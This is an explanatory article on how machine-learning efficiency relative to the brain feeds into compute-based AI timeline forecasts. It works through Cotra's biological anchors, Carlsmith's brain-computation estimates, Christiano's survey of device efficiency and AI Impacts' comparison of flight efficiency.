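# How efficient machine learning is compared with the brain, and what that does to compute-based AI forecasts

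## From brain computation to an AI compute requirement

The efficiency of machine learning compared with the brain is the ratio of the computation an artificial learning system needs for a job to the computation a brain uses for the same job. Some forecasts of when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive depend heavily on this ratio, because forecasters use it to convert an estimate of how much computation a brain does into an estimate of how much an AI system will need.

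An influential forecast of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a four-part draft that she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. "TAI" stands for transformative AI. Cotra asks in which year a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI model whose many running copies would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In economic terms she has in mind a tenfold rise in the rate of growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. The research organisation Epoch AI, in a summary of the 2020 report, divides her problem in two: how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and when someone could pay for it. The brain enters in the first half. Cotra's starting figure for it draws on a companion study by her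 colleague Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

### Units and terms

Both authors count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation, so multiplying 2.5 by 4,000 takes one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The V100, a graphics chip that sold for roughly $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performs about 4e17 FLOP/s, which is between three and four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the V100.

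Most current machine learning uses neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a parameter. In the simplest designs, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a network with a million parameters needs about two million FLOP to turn one input into one output. For typical designs, Cotra estimates between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per pass.

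Training sets a network's parameters, and inference is running the trained network on an input. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's method, illustrates training with photographs of dogs and cats. The network starts in a random state, and the training program shows it a million labelled pictures, adjusting its connections slightly towards the right answer after each one. Because training runs the network many times, it takes far more computation than inference. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as many. On a V100 at full speed, labelling one picture would take a ten-thousandth of a second and training would take a little over a day.

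Engineers can run the same network quickly or slowly, so its FLOP/s is a poor way to compare it with a brain. Cotra instead uses FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the amount of a model's processing that corresponds to one second of human thought or experience. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model one subjective second is the processing of three or four words. A model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second therefore uses about the same FLOP per subjective second as the brain. Subjective seconds also measure how much experience a model gets in training. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra converts to about 100 billion subjective seconds, or some 3,000 years of reading.

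### Why a forecaster would start from the brain

In 2020, the brain was the only system that everyone agreed had general intelligence. Epoch AI describes its role in Cotra's argument as a "proof of concept". Some amount of computation produced a mind that can learn science and run companies, so that amount is at least informative about how much a machine would need. People can roughly estimate it because neuroscientists have measured how many cells and connections a brain has and how often they are active.

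Before machine learning reached its present scale, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made forecasts by asking when affordable computers would equal the brain in processing power. The standard objection is that a fast computer does nothing of interest without the right software, and Moravec and Kurzweil needed further arguments to answer it. Carlsmith's version of the objection, specific to machine learning, is that a developer needs enough hardware to train a system as well as to run it. This version is easier to work with because training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. A forecast that includes the computation needed for training therefore accounts for part of what it takes to produce the software.

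Compute-based forecasts assume that computation is what holds AI back. Epoch AI offers some support for this assumption, noting that many methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more computation to run them on. Karnofsky points out that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at the task that matters, and that the last of these could be prohibitively hard.

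### Carlsmith's count

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating brain computation. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which means counting the brain's signalling events and assigning each a cost in FLOP. (The main alternative, the functional method, scales up from a program that does the work of one brain region.)

The method requires deciding which biological details to leave out. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell matters to what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main signals are spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that a neuron sends down a long fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the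 receiving neuron's voltage. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron spikes too.

The estimate starts with the number of synapses and their average firing rate. The brain has about 1e11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Earlier authors often assumed a firing rate of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells. Multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second.

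In the simplest model, each event takes one FLOP, because a spike just adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the voltage of the receiving neuron. But real synapses release their chemicals with a certain probability, and the effect rises and fades over milliseconds. One published estimate that includes this time course is 40 FLOP per event, so Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 to leave a margin.

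A simulation must also compute whether each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but firing decisions can still take as much compute as synapses, because a simulation may have to update every neuron each millisecond whether or not a spike arrives. A simple "integrate-and-fire" model, which adds up inputs until they reach a threshold, takes about 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1e6. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work.

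| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for all synapses | 1e13 | 1e17 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 | 1e6 |
| FLOP/s for firing decisions, 1e11 neurons | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Carlsmith argues that the same compute estimate probably also covers learning, which changes the strength of synapses over time, and slower or more diffuse signals such as hormones and electric fields, though he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. His range for the whole brain is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks 1e15 is more likely than not to be enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

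The true figure could lie outside even this range of four orders of magnitude. The most striking evidence for a higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running it would take 2e10 FLOP/s, or 2e21 FLOP/s for all 1e11 neurons in the brain. He gives this estimate little weight, because the team thought a smaller network might be enough and because the compute needed to predict a system is a poor guide to what the system can compute. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but could not be used as one. The true figure could also be lower, since neurons are noisy and often redundant, and modeling what large groups of them do together might take far less compute than modeling each one. Carlsmith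 finds the arguments for lower numbers somewhat stronger.

Agreement with earlier estimates adds less support than it might appear to, because most of them also multiply synapses by firing rates and would share any error in that approach. Neuroscience also has no successful simulation of a small nervous system to check the approach against. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

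### What the figure means

Carlsmith's estimate is an amount of computation that would be enough to reproduce what a brain can do, given the right software. It neither implies nor requires that brains perform floating-point arithmetic. It covers only arithmetic, so a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

He explains the point with a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one existing bridge, made of steel, could work out how many bricks would replace that much steel. They might find that 100,000 are enough. That might not be the minimum, since a cleverer design might use fewer, and there is no clear answer to how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge.

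The condition "with the right software" matters to forecasters because the compute budget could be ample in principle but too small for any system that engineers know how to build. Carlsmith leaves open how hard the software would be to create, but Cotra has to make a judgment about it.

### The anchors

In the 2020 report, an anchor is an amount of computation taken from biology and used as the starting point for estimating how much AI needs. Cotra uses six, because there is no single answer to how much computation went into "training" a human brain. Four depend on the horizon length, which is roughly how long a model must run, in subjective time, before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

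- The short-horizon neural network anchor is a model that runs on about as much computation as a brain, has as many parameters as a 2020 network of that size would have, and gets useful feedback after about half a subjective minute.
- The medium-horizon neural network anchor is the same model with feedback after about nine subjective hours.
- The long-horizon neural network anchor is the same model again with feedback after about a subjective year.
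- The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but allows only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8.
- The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs between birth and the age of about 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP.

(The horizons given here are the midpoints of wide ranges.) For the neural network and genome anchors, Cotra gets from a model's size to its training cost by multiplication:

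training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The horizon length is the middle term. For the last term, she uses a rule fitted to existing systems that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. Her worked example is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds). The rule then gives about 6e10 data points, and multiplying the three terms gives about 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost some $200 million at the prices she assumes.

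The lifetime anchor estimates training compute directly from the computation a brain performs as an infant grows into a productive adult. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 1e24 FLOP. If machine learning were exactly as efficient as the brain, 1e24 FLOP would also train a transformative model. Google used about 2.5e24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM, according to Epoch AI's figures from 2022, but PaLM did not cause economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

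Cotra converts brain-derived figures into machine-learning ones with an efficiency multiplier, which exceeds 1 where machine learning is less efficient than the brain. Her median is 10 for running a model and 1,000 for the computation of a human upbringing. Both multipliers depend on how many FLOP a human-designed system would need to do a job that a brain does with a given number of FLOP, which neuroscience alone cannot settle.

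## The multipliers in the 2020 report

Cotra applies an efficiency multiplier at different steps for different anchors. For the three neural network anchors and the genome anchor, she multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by 10 to get the FLOP per subjective second of a transformative model, then works out the compute needed to train it. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplies the total computation of a human upbringing by 1,000, which gives the training compute directly. For the evolution anchor, her median multiplier is 1.

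| Anchor | Quantity multiplied | Median factor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain FLOP/s | 10 | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain FLOP/s | 10 | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain FLOP/s | 10 | 1e38 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s | 10 | 3e33 | 10% |
| Lifetime | FLOP of an upbringing | 1,000 | 1e27 | 5% |
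| Evolution | FLOP of all evolution | 1 | 1e41 | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the training run that would work with the least compute. She reserves the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The runtime multiplier of 10 affects anchors with 75% of the weight, while the larger lifetime multiplier affects an anchor with 5%. When Cotra released the draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

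### The runtime multiplier

Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and centres her distribution for a transformative model on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, she explained that this tenfold increase combines two adjustments, one upward and one downward.

The first adjustment is for what the model has to do. Cotra imagines a "virtual human" that could do any job a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. Such a system would be transformative, but a somewhat less capable one might be too, since it could exceed people in some areas while having gaps in others. She thought this would allow a model about a tenth the size of the brain if human designs were as good as evolution's. The second adjustment is for the quality of human designs, which she puts at "a couple of orders of magnitude" worse than nature's,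 based partly on AI researcher Paul Christiano's survey of engineered devices. Multiplying a tenth by a hundred gives a model about ten times the size of the brain.

The runtime multiplier therefore combines an efficiency factor of about 100 with a discount for the job not requiring a whole brain. A comparison between a machine and a brain on the same task is evidence only about the efficiency factor. If such comparisons showed that machines need ten times the brain's computation, the runtime multiplier would be 1 by Cotra's reasoning.

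According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Cotra also asked whether AI systems seem about as impressive as animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation, such as honeybees. Alexander was unpersuaded by the comparison ("I have no idea what this means") and says she decided to penalise AI by one order of magnitude.

Cotra allows about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of the median, so the multiplier could be as low as 0.01 or as high as 10,000. A multiplier below 1 means that a model needs less computation than a brain. She is also uncertain about how much computation the brain does, which widens the range further. For the neural network and genome anchors, only the product of the brain figure and the multiplier matters, so a reader who thinks the brain does 1e14 FLOP/s and that the multiplier is 100 will get the same central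 estimates of training compute as Cotra. The lifetime anchor uses the brain figure without the runtime multiplier, so that reader's estimate would be ten times lower than hers.

The multiplier also ties the estimate to a particular year. Cotra told Filan that the basic argument about the brain's computing power would have worked equally well in 1950 or 1960. A forecaster then might have centred the estimate in the same place, despite having much worse algorithms. In her defence, Cotra says her multiplier rests partly on a comparison of current technology with nature, which would have looked worse in 1960. She also says she made the distribution wide enough that shifting it by ten years' worth of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change the overall picture.

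Cotra accounts for progress after 2020 separately. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, which cuts the compute needed for training roughly tenfold in a decade. The multiplier of 10 therefore describes the algorithms of 2020 and doesn't imply a permanent gap between brains and machines.

### From the size of a model to its training cost

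For the neural network and genome anchors, Cotra turns a model's size into a training cost with the multiplication described in the previous section. In symbols:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α (alpha) are constants that relate data to parameters, so that K × P^α is the number of data points. Their central values are about 1,700 and 0.8.

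Because α is a little below 1, the data needed grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters. A network with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 (10^0.8) times as many data points.

P depends on F. Existing networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, so Cotra needs to know how many inputs a transformative model would process per subjective second. She settles on 0.1 to 10 for three reasons. Synapses, which play roughly the role of parameters, receive 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, so a model that handled one word at a time would need a few passes per second to keep up. Human reaction times range from about 250 milliseconds to about 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players, or 4 to 10 actions a second.

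Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Cotra expects researchers to aim for the upper part of this range, since a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She therefore sets P about 30 times (1.5 orders of magnitude) lower than F. A model with an F of 1e16 then has about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the synapses in a human brain.

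H does not depend on F, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds and her medium ones from 1,000 to a million. Within each range she treats every tenfold step as equally likely, so the midpoint of the short range is about 32 seconds.

### Why the runtime multiplier counts twice

A larger F raises the cost of training in two ways. Each subjective second of training takes more computation, and the model also has more parameters, so it needs more data. Writing P as F divided by 10^1.5 and substituting it into the formula shows the combined effect:

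Train FLOP = H × K × F × (F / 10^1.5)^α = (H × K / 10^(1.5α)) × F^(1+α)

Nothing in the first bracket depends on F. With α at 0.8, training compute grows as F^1.8, so multiplying F by 10 multiplies it by 10^1.8, or about 63. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude, which would be exact if α were 1.

For example, in the short-horizon anchor, a runtime multiplier of 10 makes F 1e16 and P about 3e14. Raising P to the power 0.8 gives 4e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives about 7e14 data points. Each data point lasts 32 subjective seconds at 1e16 FLOP per second, so it takes 3.2e17 FLOP. The total is about 2e32 FLOP. The same calculation with other multipliers gives the following results.

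| Runtime multiplier | F | Parameters | Data points | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e15 | 3e13 | 1e14 | 3e30 |
| 10 | 1e16 | 3e14 | 7e14 | 2e32 |
| 100 | 1e17 | 3e15 | 4e15 | 1e34 |

The middle row is about 20 times higher than Cotra's short-horizon median of 1e31. She uses full probability distributions for F, K, α and H, so her result need not equal the product of their central values. Astral Codex Ten simplifies her result to H × 1e30 FLOP, or about 3e31 FLOP for a 32-second horizon. The absolute figures are therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten, even given her assumptions. The ratio between consecutive rows depends only on α.

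Uncertainty about the multiplier grows in the same way, so three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in F become 5.4 in training compute, a factor of about 250,000 in each direction. This helps explain why Cotra's overall estimate of the training requirement, as she told Filan, spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The double effect assumes, perhaps wrongly, that machine learning makes up for its inefficiency with bigger networks, which have more parameters to train. If the extra computation instead went into using each parameter more often, F would rise but P would not, and the multiplier would count only once. Cotra acknowledges that the ratio of FLOP to parameters is only a rough empirical regularity. The chess computer Deep Blue did a lot of computation with few learned parameters, while Google's language model GShard uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each pass.

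### The lifetime multiplier

The lifetime anchor makes no assumption about a model's size. Cotra takes the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs in the billion seconds of an upbringing and multiplies it by a factor with a median of 1,000, for a median of about 1e27 FLOP. The factor has a skew-log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve with one side stretched out, in this case the right. The standard deviation is about five orders of magnitude. Cotra gives a "~50% chance" that 1,000 times the computation of an upbringing would be enough, and if it is not, the requirement could be much larger.

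She gives four reasons for a larger factor here than the 10 she uses at runtime.

1. Existing models already need far more data than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar, a system that the AI laboratory DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft, on about 10,000. Neither was transformative, and Cotra does not expect larger models to need much less.
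2. The runtime multiplier counts twice in the neural network anchors. One order of magnitude in the size of the model becomes about two in its training, so a multiplier applied directly to training should be larger to begin with.
3. Running a brain is like the energy a device consumes in use, and bringing one up is like the energy needed to manufacture it. In Christiano's survey, human-made devices were typically one to three orders of magnitude worse than nature in energy consumption and three to five worse in manufacturing cost.
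4. Babies may start with knowledge that evolution supplied, such as what a face looks like, how languages are structured or how objects behave. Researchers might have to find out by trial and error how to build this into a model, or else the model would have to spend extra computation at the start to catch up.

Cotra then writes that she settled on three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily". The first reason suggests a multiplier of roughly 1,000 to 100,000, assuming that a transformative model runs on ten times the brain's computation and needs between 100 and 10,000 lifetimes of experience. The second would raise the multiplier from 10 to about 100. The third suggests 1,000 to 100,000, and the fourth has no number attached. A median of 1,000 is at the low end of what the first and third reasons imply.

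This is partly because Cotra chose the figure assuming that the lifetime anchor is right, which she doubts. The anchors she prefers imply a much wider gap between machine learning and human learning. The short-horizon anchor has a median of 1e31 FLOP, ten million times the computation a human brain does while growing up, and the medium-horizon median is 30 billion times that computation. The multiplier of 1,000 is therefore a poor summary of how inefficient she thinks machine learning is.

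Cotra describes two ways the lifetime anchor could hold. In the first, a model runs on only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and gets feedback every 1 to 10 seconds. Its runtime multiplier would be between 0.0001 and 0.001, far below the 0.01 at the bottom of her range. She thinks this is quite unlikely, because architectures designed by humans would have to be much more efficient than the brain's. In the second, a brain-sized model learns from vastly less data than current trends predict, and she knows of no plausible way to achieve this quickly.

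Cotra told Filan that some people had argued for the lifetime anchor because learning to be a human would differ from learning a single task. They suggested that with the right sequence of lessons, a model would pick up the basics quickly and at some point start to learn by its own, more efficient methods. She gave their judgment some weight but did not find the argument convincing, because models trained up to then had always taken longer than people to learn a task.

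Cotra also lowers the probability of small training requirements. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP to train and cost around $1 million, and she argues that if so little computation could produce a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She therefore sets the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero, and reduces the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP by an amount that shrinks towards the top of that range. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon one, but less than 5% of any other. The adjustment raises the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, so the typical multiplier becomes closer to 10,000 than 1,000.

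People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected to this step because it counts against their view before any argument about algorithms begins. They thought Cotra trusted markets too much. She replied that the adjustment is mild. If the model cost $1 million, she thought someone would almost certainly have built it already, but at $30 billion she was indifferent.

### The genome and evolution anchors

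The genome anchor uses the same F as the neural network anchors, centred on 1e16, but takes P from the 7.5e8 bytes of the human genome. A larger F doesn't change the number of parameters, so the runtime multiplier enters the training compute estimate only once. A tenfold increase in F therefore raises training compute tenfold, compared with 63-fold for a neural network anchor.

Cotra applies no correction to the parameter count. For simplicity, she centres it on the genome's size and allows three orders of magnitude either way, to match the width of the runtime multiplier. She notes that a more careful estimate would consider how human-designed architectures compare with the genome as a compact description of a brain, and how much of the genome concerns the brain. The genome anchor requires an architecture unlike any in use in 2020, one that uses millions of FLOP per parameter per step, compared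 with 1 to 100 for existing networks. She doubts that researchers could design one quickly.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra starts with the time since the first neurons evolved, about 1e16 seconds. She assumes that around 1e21 of humanity's ancestors were alive at any one time, and that each performed about as much computation as a nematode (a tiny worm), or 1e4 FLOP/s. The product is 1e41 FLOP. She includes the same uncertainty about the quality of human architectures as in the runtime estimate, and multiplies by a skewed distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. This time the long tail is on the left, because she sees a substantial chance that far less computation would be enough.

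A median of 1 implies that human-designed training is no better than natural selection at finding an intelligent system, but Cotra thinks researchers could improve on natural selection. Animal populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and whether an animal survives and reproduces is a very noisy measure of its intelligence. She keeps the median at 1, which she calls "an easy fudge", partly to keep the report simple and partly because her count may be too low in other respects. For example, it omits the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals.

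Existing systems suggest the factor could be well below 1. Cotra estimates that all of AlphaStar's training took less computation than humanity's ancestors performed in one second. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which biologists believe resembled tiny jellyfish.

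## Engineered devices compared with their biological counterparts

Cotra thinks human designs trail nature's by a "couple of orders of magnitude", an estimate she bases partly on technologies outside AI. Many problems, such as pumping blood and detecting light, have both engineered and evolved solutions. If the engineered ones trail by a similar factor on most of these problems, the same factor might hold for learning systems. Cotra gave Filan two examples. An eye resolves more detail than a camera, takes up less space and requires far fewer calories to make. A solar panel converts sunlight into energy more efficiently than a leaf but is much more expensive to manufacture. She attributed nature's lead to evolution having had billions of years, while camera designers have had about a century.

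### Christiano's survey

Cotra relies on an informal eight-page survey in which Christiano compared seven kinds of device with organs or organisms that do a similar job. He looked at how much energy or mass each one needs to reach a given level of performance. He concluded that human artefacts are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four. He called the gap "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent".

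Christiano's table of results does not always match the rough calculations he gives for most of them in the text. The figures below are orders of magnitude. The payback period is how long a device must run to capture or store as much energy as it took to make.

| Device | Measure | His summary table | His calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 3 worse | 2–3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 1–2 worse | 1–2 worse |
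| Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better | Slightly better |
| Solar panel | Payback period | 4 worse | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 worse | 3 worse |
| V100 chip | FLOP/s per watt | 1–2 worse | 1.5 worse |
| V100 chip | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse | 5 worse |
| Photodetector | Performance for a given power | 3–4 worse | 3 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy used | 2 worse | None given |

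The dialysis case shows how rough the method is. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts and a patient needs it for about 10 hours a week, or 6% of the time, so it uses about 170 watts on average. Christiano did not know how much energy kidneys use, so he guessed half a watt, reasoning that the body runs on about 80 watts and that kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass. That would make the machine about 340 times worse. But kidneys use much more energy than their weight suggests. Physiologists usually put their share of the body's resting consumption at 7% to 10%, or about 6 to 8 watts, which would make the machine 20 to 30 times worse.

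For the photodetector, Christiano started from *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye* (Skorka and Joseph, 2011), which compared 24 image sensors with the eye on properties such as power consumption, resolution and noise. It scored each sensor by the property on which it fell furthest short of the eye. These gaps ranged from 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The sensors usually did worst on the faintest light they could use or on dynamic range, the span between the darkest and brightest light they could handle.

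To get one figure for overall performance, Christiano considered multiplying a sensor's shortfalls together, because a designer can usually improve one property of a sensor by using proportionally more power. The most balanced sensor in the paper, a 2003 chip made by Atmel, used about 10 times the eye's power and had 10 times lower resolution in time and 100 times less precision, for a combined factor of 10,000. He put the Atmel chip four to five orders of magnitude behind the eye and most of the other sensors about six.

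He then lowered his estimate of the gap, because the eye does not achieve all of its measured figures at once. The figure for sharpness, for example, applies to the centre of the visual field, and most of the field is much blurrier. His final estimate was three to four orders of magnitude for the Atmel chip and about three for photodetectors in general. The same measurements can therefore give a gap anywhere from a factor of 40, for the best sensor scored on its weakest property, to a factor of a million.

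Christiano compared a V100 doing 5e13 FLOP/s on 300 watts with a brain doing 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, which makes the brain about 300 times more energy-efficient. He reduced this to about 30 because the chip works at a higher numerical precision than a brain probably needs and because he thought 1e15 was high for the brain. This row is at least as uncertain as Carlsmith's estimate. If the brain does 1e13 FLOP/s, the unadjusted gap is only a factor of 3, and if it does 1e17, the gap is 30,000. Energy per operation also affects the price of computation, which the 2020 report already models separately.

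The energy storage row compares a plant that turns electricity into liquefied methane with a liver that turns sugar into fat. The plant needs about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, and the liver needs about 12. That is a factor of 1,700, closer to three orders of magnitude than the two in the summary table. The locomotion row has no calculation behind it, only notes on what to compare. According to the notes, a 20-kilogram robot arm lifts 5 kilograms and a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20. That makes the human arm 20 times stronger for its weight, but the notes contain no estimate of the difference in energy.

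Six of the nine rows concern a device's efficiency in use, excluding payback and manufacturing. Their median is about 1.75 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 55), using figures from either the summary table or the calculations. Cotra restates the survey's result as one to three orders of magnitude for energy, which fits these rows better than Christiano's own headline range of two to three.

In her forecast, a factor of 55 gives a runtime multiplier of about 5 after her tenfold reduction for a job that does not need a whole brain, while the middle of Christiano's headline range gives about 30. In the neural network anchors, training compute grows as the 1.8th power of model size, so the two multipliers lead to training requirements about 20 times apart.

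### What the manufacturing figures are worth

Cotra puts the manufacturing gap at three to five orders of magnitude and uses it to support her lifetime multiplier. Christiano's headline implies a larger gap of four to seven orders of magnitude, because it adds two to four to the original two to three. Elsewhere in the document he calls six typical. Multiplying the 1e24 FLOP of a human upbringing by these gaps gives 1e27 to 1e29 FLOP for Cotra and 1e28 to 1e31 for Christiano. The top of Christiano's range equals the median of the short-horizon anchor.

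Christiano got these figures by converting each device's price into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. A $15,000 dialysis machine can serve 15 patients, so each patient's share is $1,000, or 20,000 kilowatt-hours. For the kidney, he counted the calories in its tissue. A 150-gram kidney contains about 225 kilocalories, or roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which is about 100,000 times less than a patient's share of the machine. He adjusted this ratio towards 10,000 because a large part of the machine's price covers intellectual property and licences.

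Energy makes up only a minority of the price of most manufactured goods, and Christiano thought the conversion might overstate evolution's performance by up to a factor of ten. He also thought counting calories could understate the resources an organ requires, though by less than a factor of ten, since predators are said to recover about a tenth of the energy their prey consumed.

The solar case provides a check on Christiano's manufacturing estimates. He estimated that making 10 square metres of solar panel takes 40,000 kilowatt-hours and growing the same area of leaf takes about 0.01. If a leaf took that little energy to grow, a plant would recover the energy in about a minute, but the fastest-growing water plants take around half a day to double in size. The leaf estimate is therefore too low by a factor of several hundred. Part of the error is arithmetic, because he takes 10 square metres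 of leaf to weigh 40 grams, when his own figure for rice leaves would make it 200 to 500. He wrote that he had little confidence in his manufacturing estimates, and the lifetime multiplier should depend very little on them.

### Flying machines and flying animals

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) examines flight in more detail. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, and Ronny Fernandez did most of the work on the study. He compared nine aircraft with two animals, the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross, by distance travelled per unit of energy and by that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. The second measure accounts for the weight a heavy flyer has to move. The table gives central estimates.

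| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang (fighter) | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Vickers Vimy (early bomber) | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
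| Paramotor (powered paraglider) | 0.079 | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.078 | 0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |

Both animals travel further per unit of energy than any of the machines. The butterfly beat the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. According to *Flights of wonder*, a note by the study's editor, the butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting what it gets from the wind. The note concludes that evolution mostly won the comparison as a whole.

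If the efficiency measure accounts for mass, the gap between the animals and the machines is much smaller. The albatross is only 2 to 8 times as efficient as the 747, and four of the machines are more efficient than the butterfly.

The two measures differ only by a factor of the flyer's mass, so dividing one column by the other gives that mass. It is about 0.6 grams for the butterfly and about 290 tonnes for the 747, nearly 500 million times as much. The distance-per-energy scores span a little over eight orders of magnitude, and differences in mass account for almost all of that. The butterfly scores far higher on this measure mainly because it is small, so we can infer little from its score about whether evolved wings are better designed than Boeing's.

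Some physics explains why the other measure varies so much less. In level flight, the wings must produce lift equal to the flyer's weight, and they cause drag in doing so. If L/D is the ratio of lift to drag and η (eta) is the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pushing the flyer forward, then

mass × distance / energy = η × (L/D) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². An airliner with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 that puts 35% of its fuel's energy into forward motion scores 0.61, the same as the study's central figure for the 747. Efficiency cannot exceed 100% and lift-to-drag ratios seldom exceed a few dozen, so every competent design ends up in a fairly narrow band. AI Impacts suspected something of the kind from the data alone, and suggested that harder efforts to improve on this measure would not lead to much higher scores.

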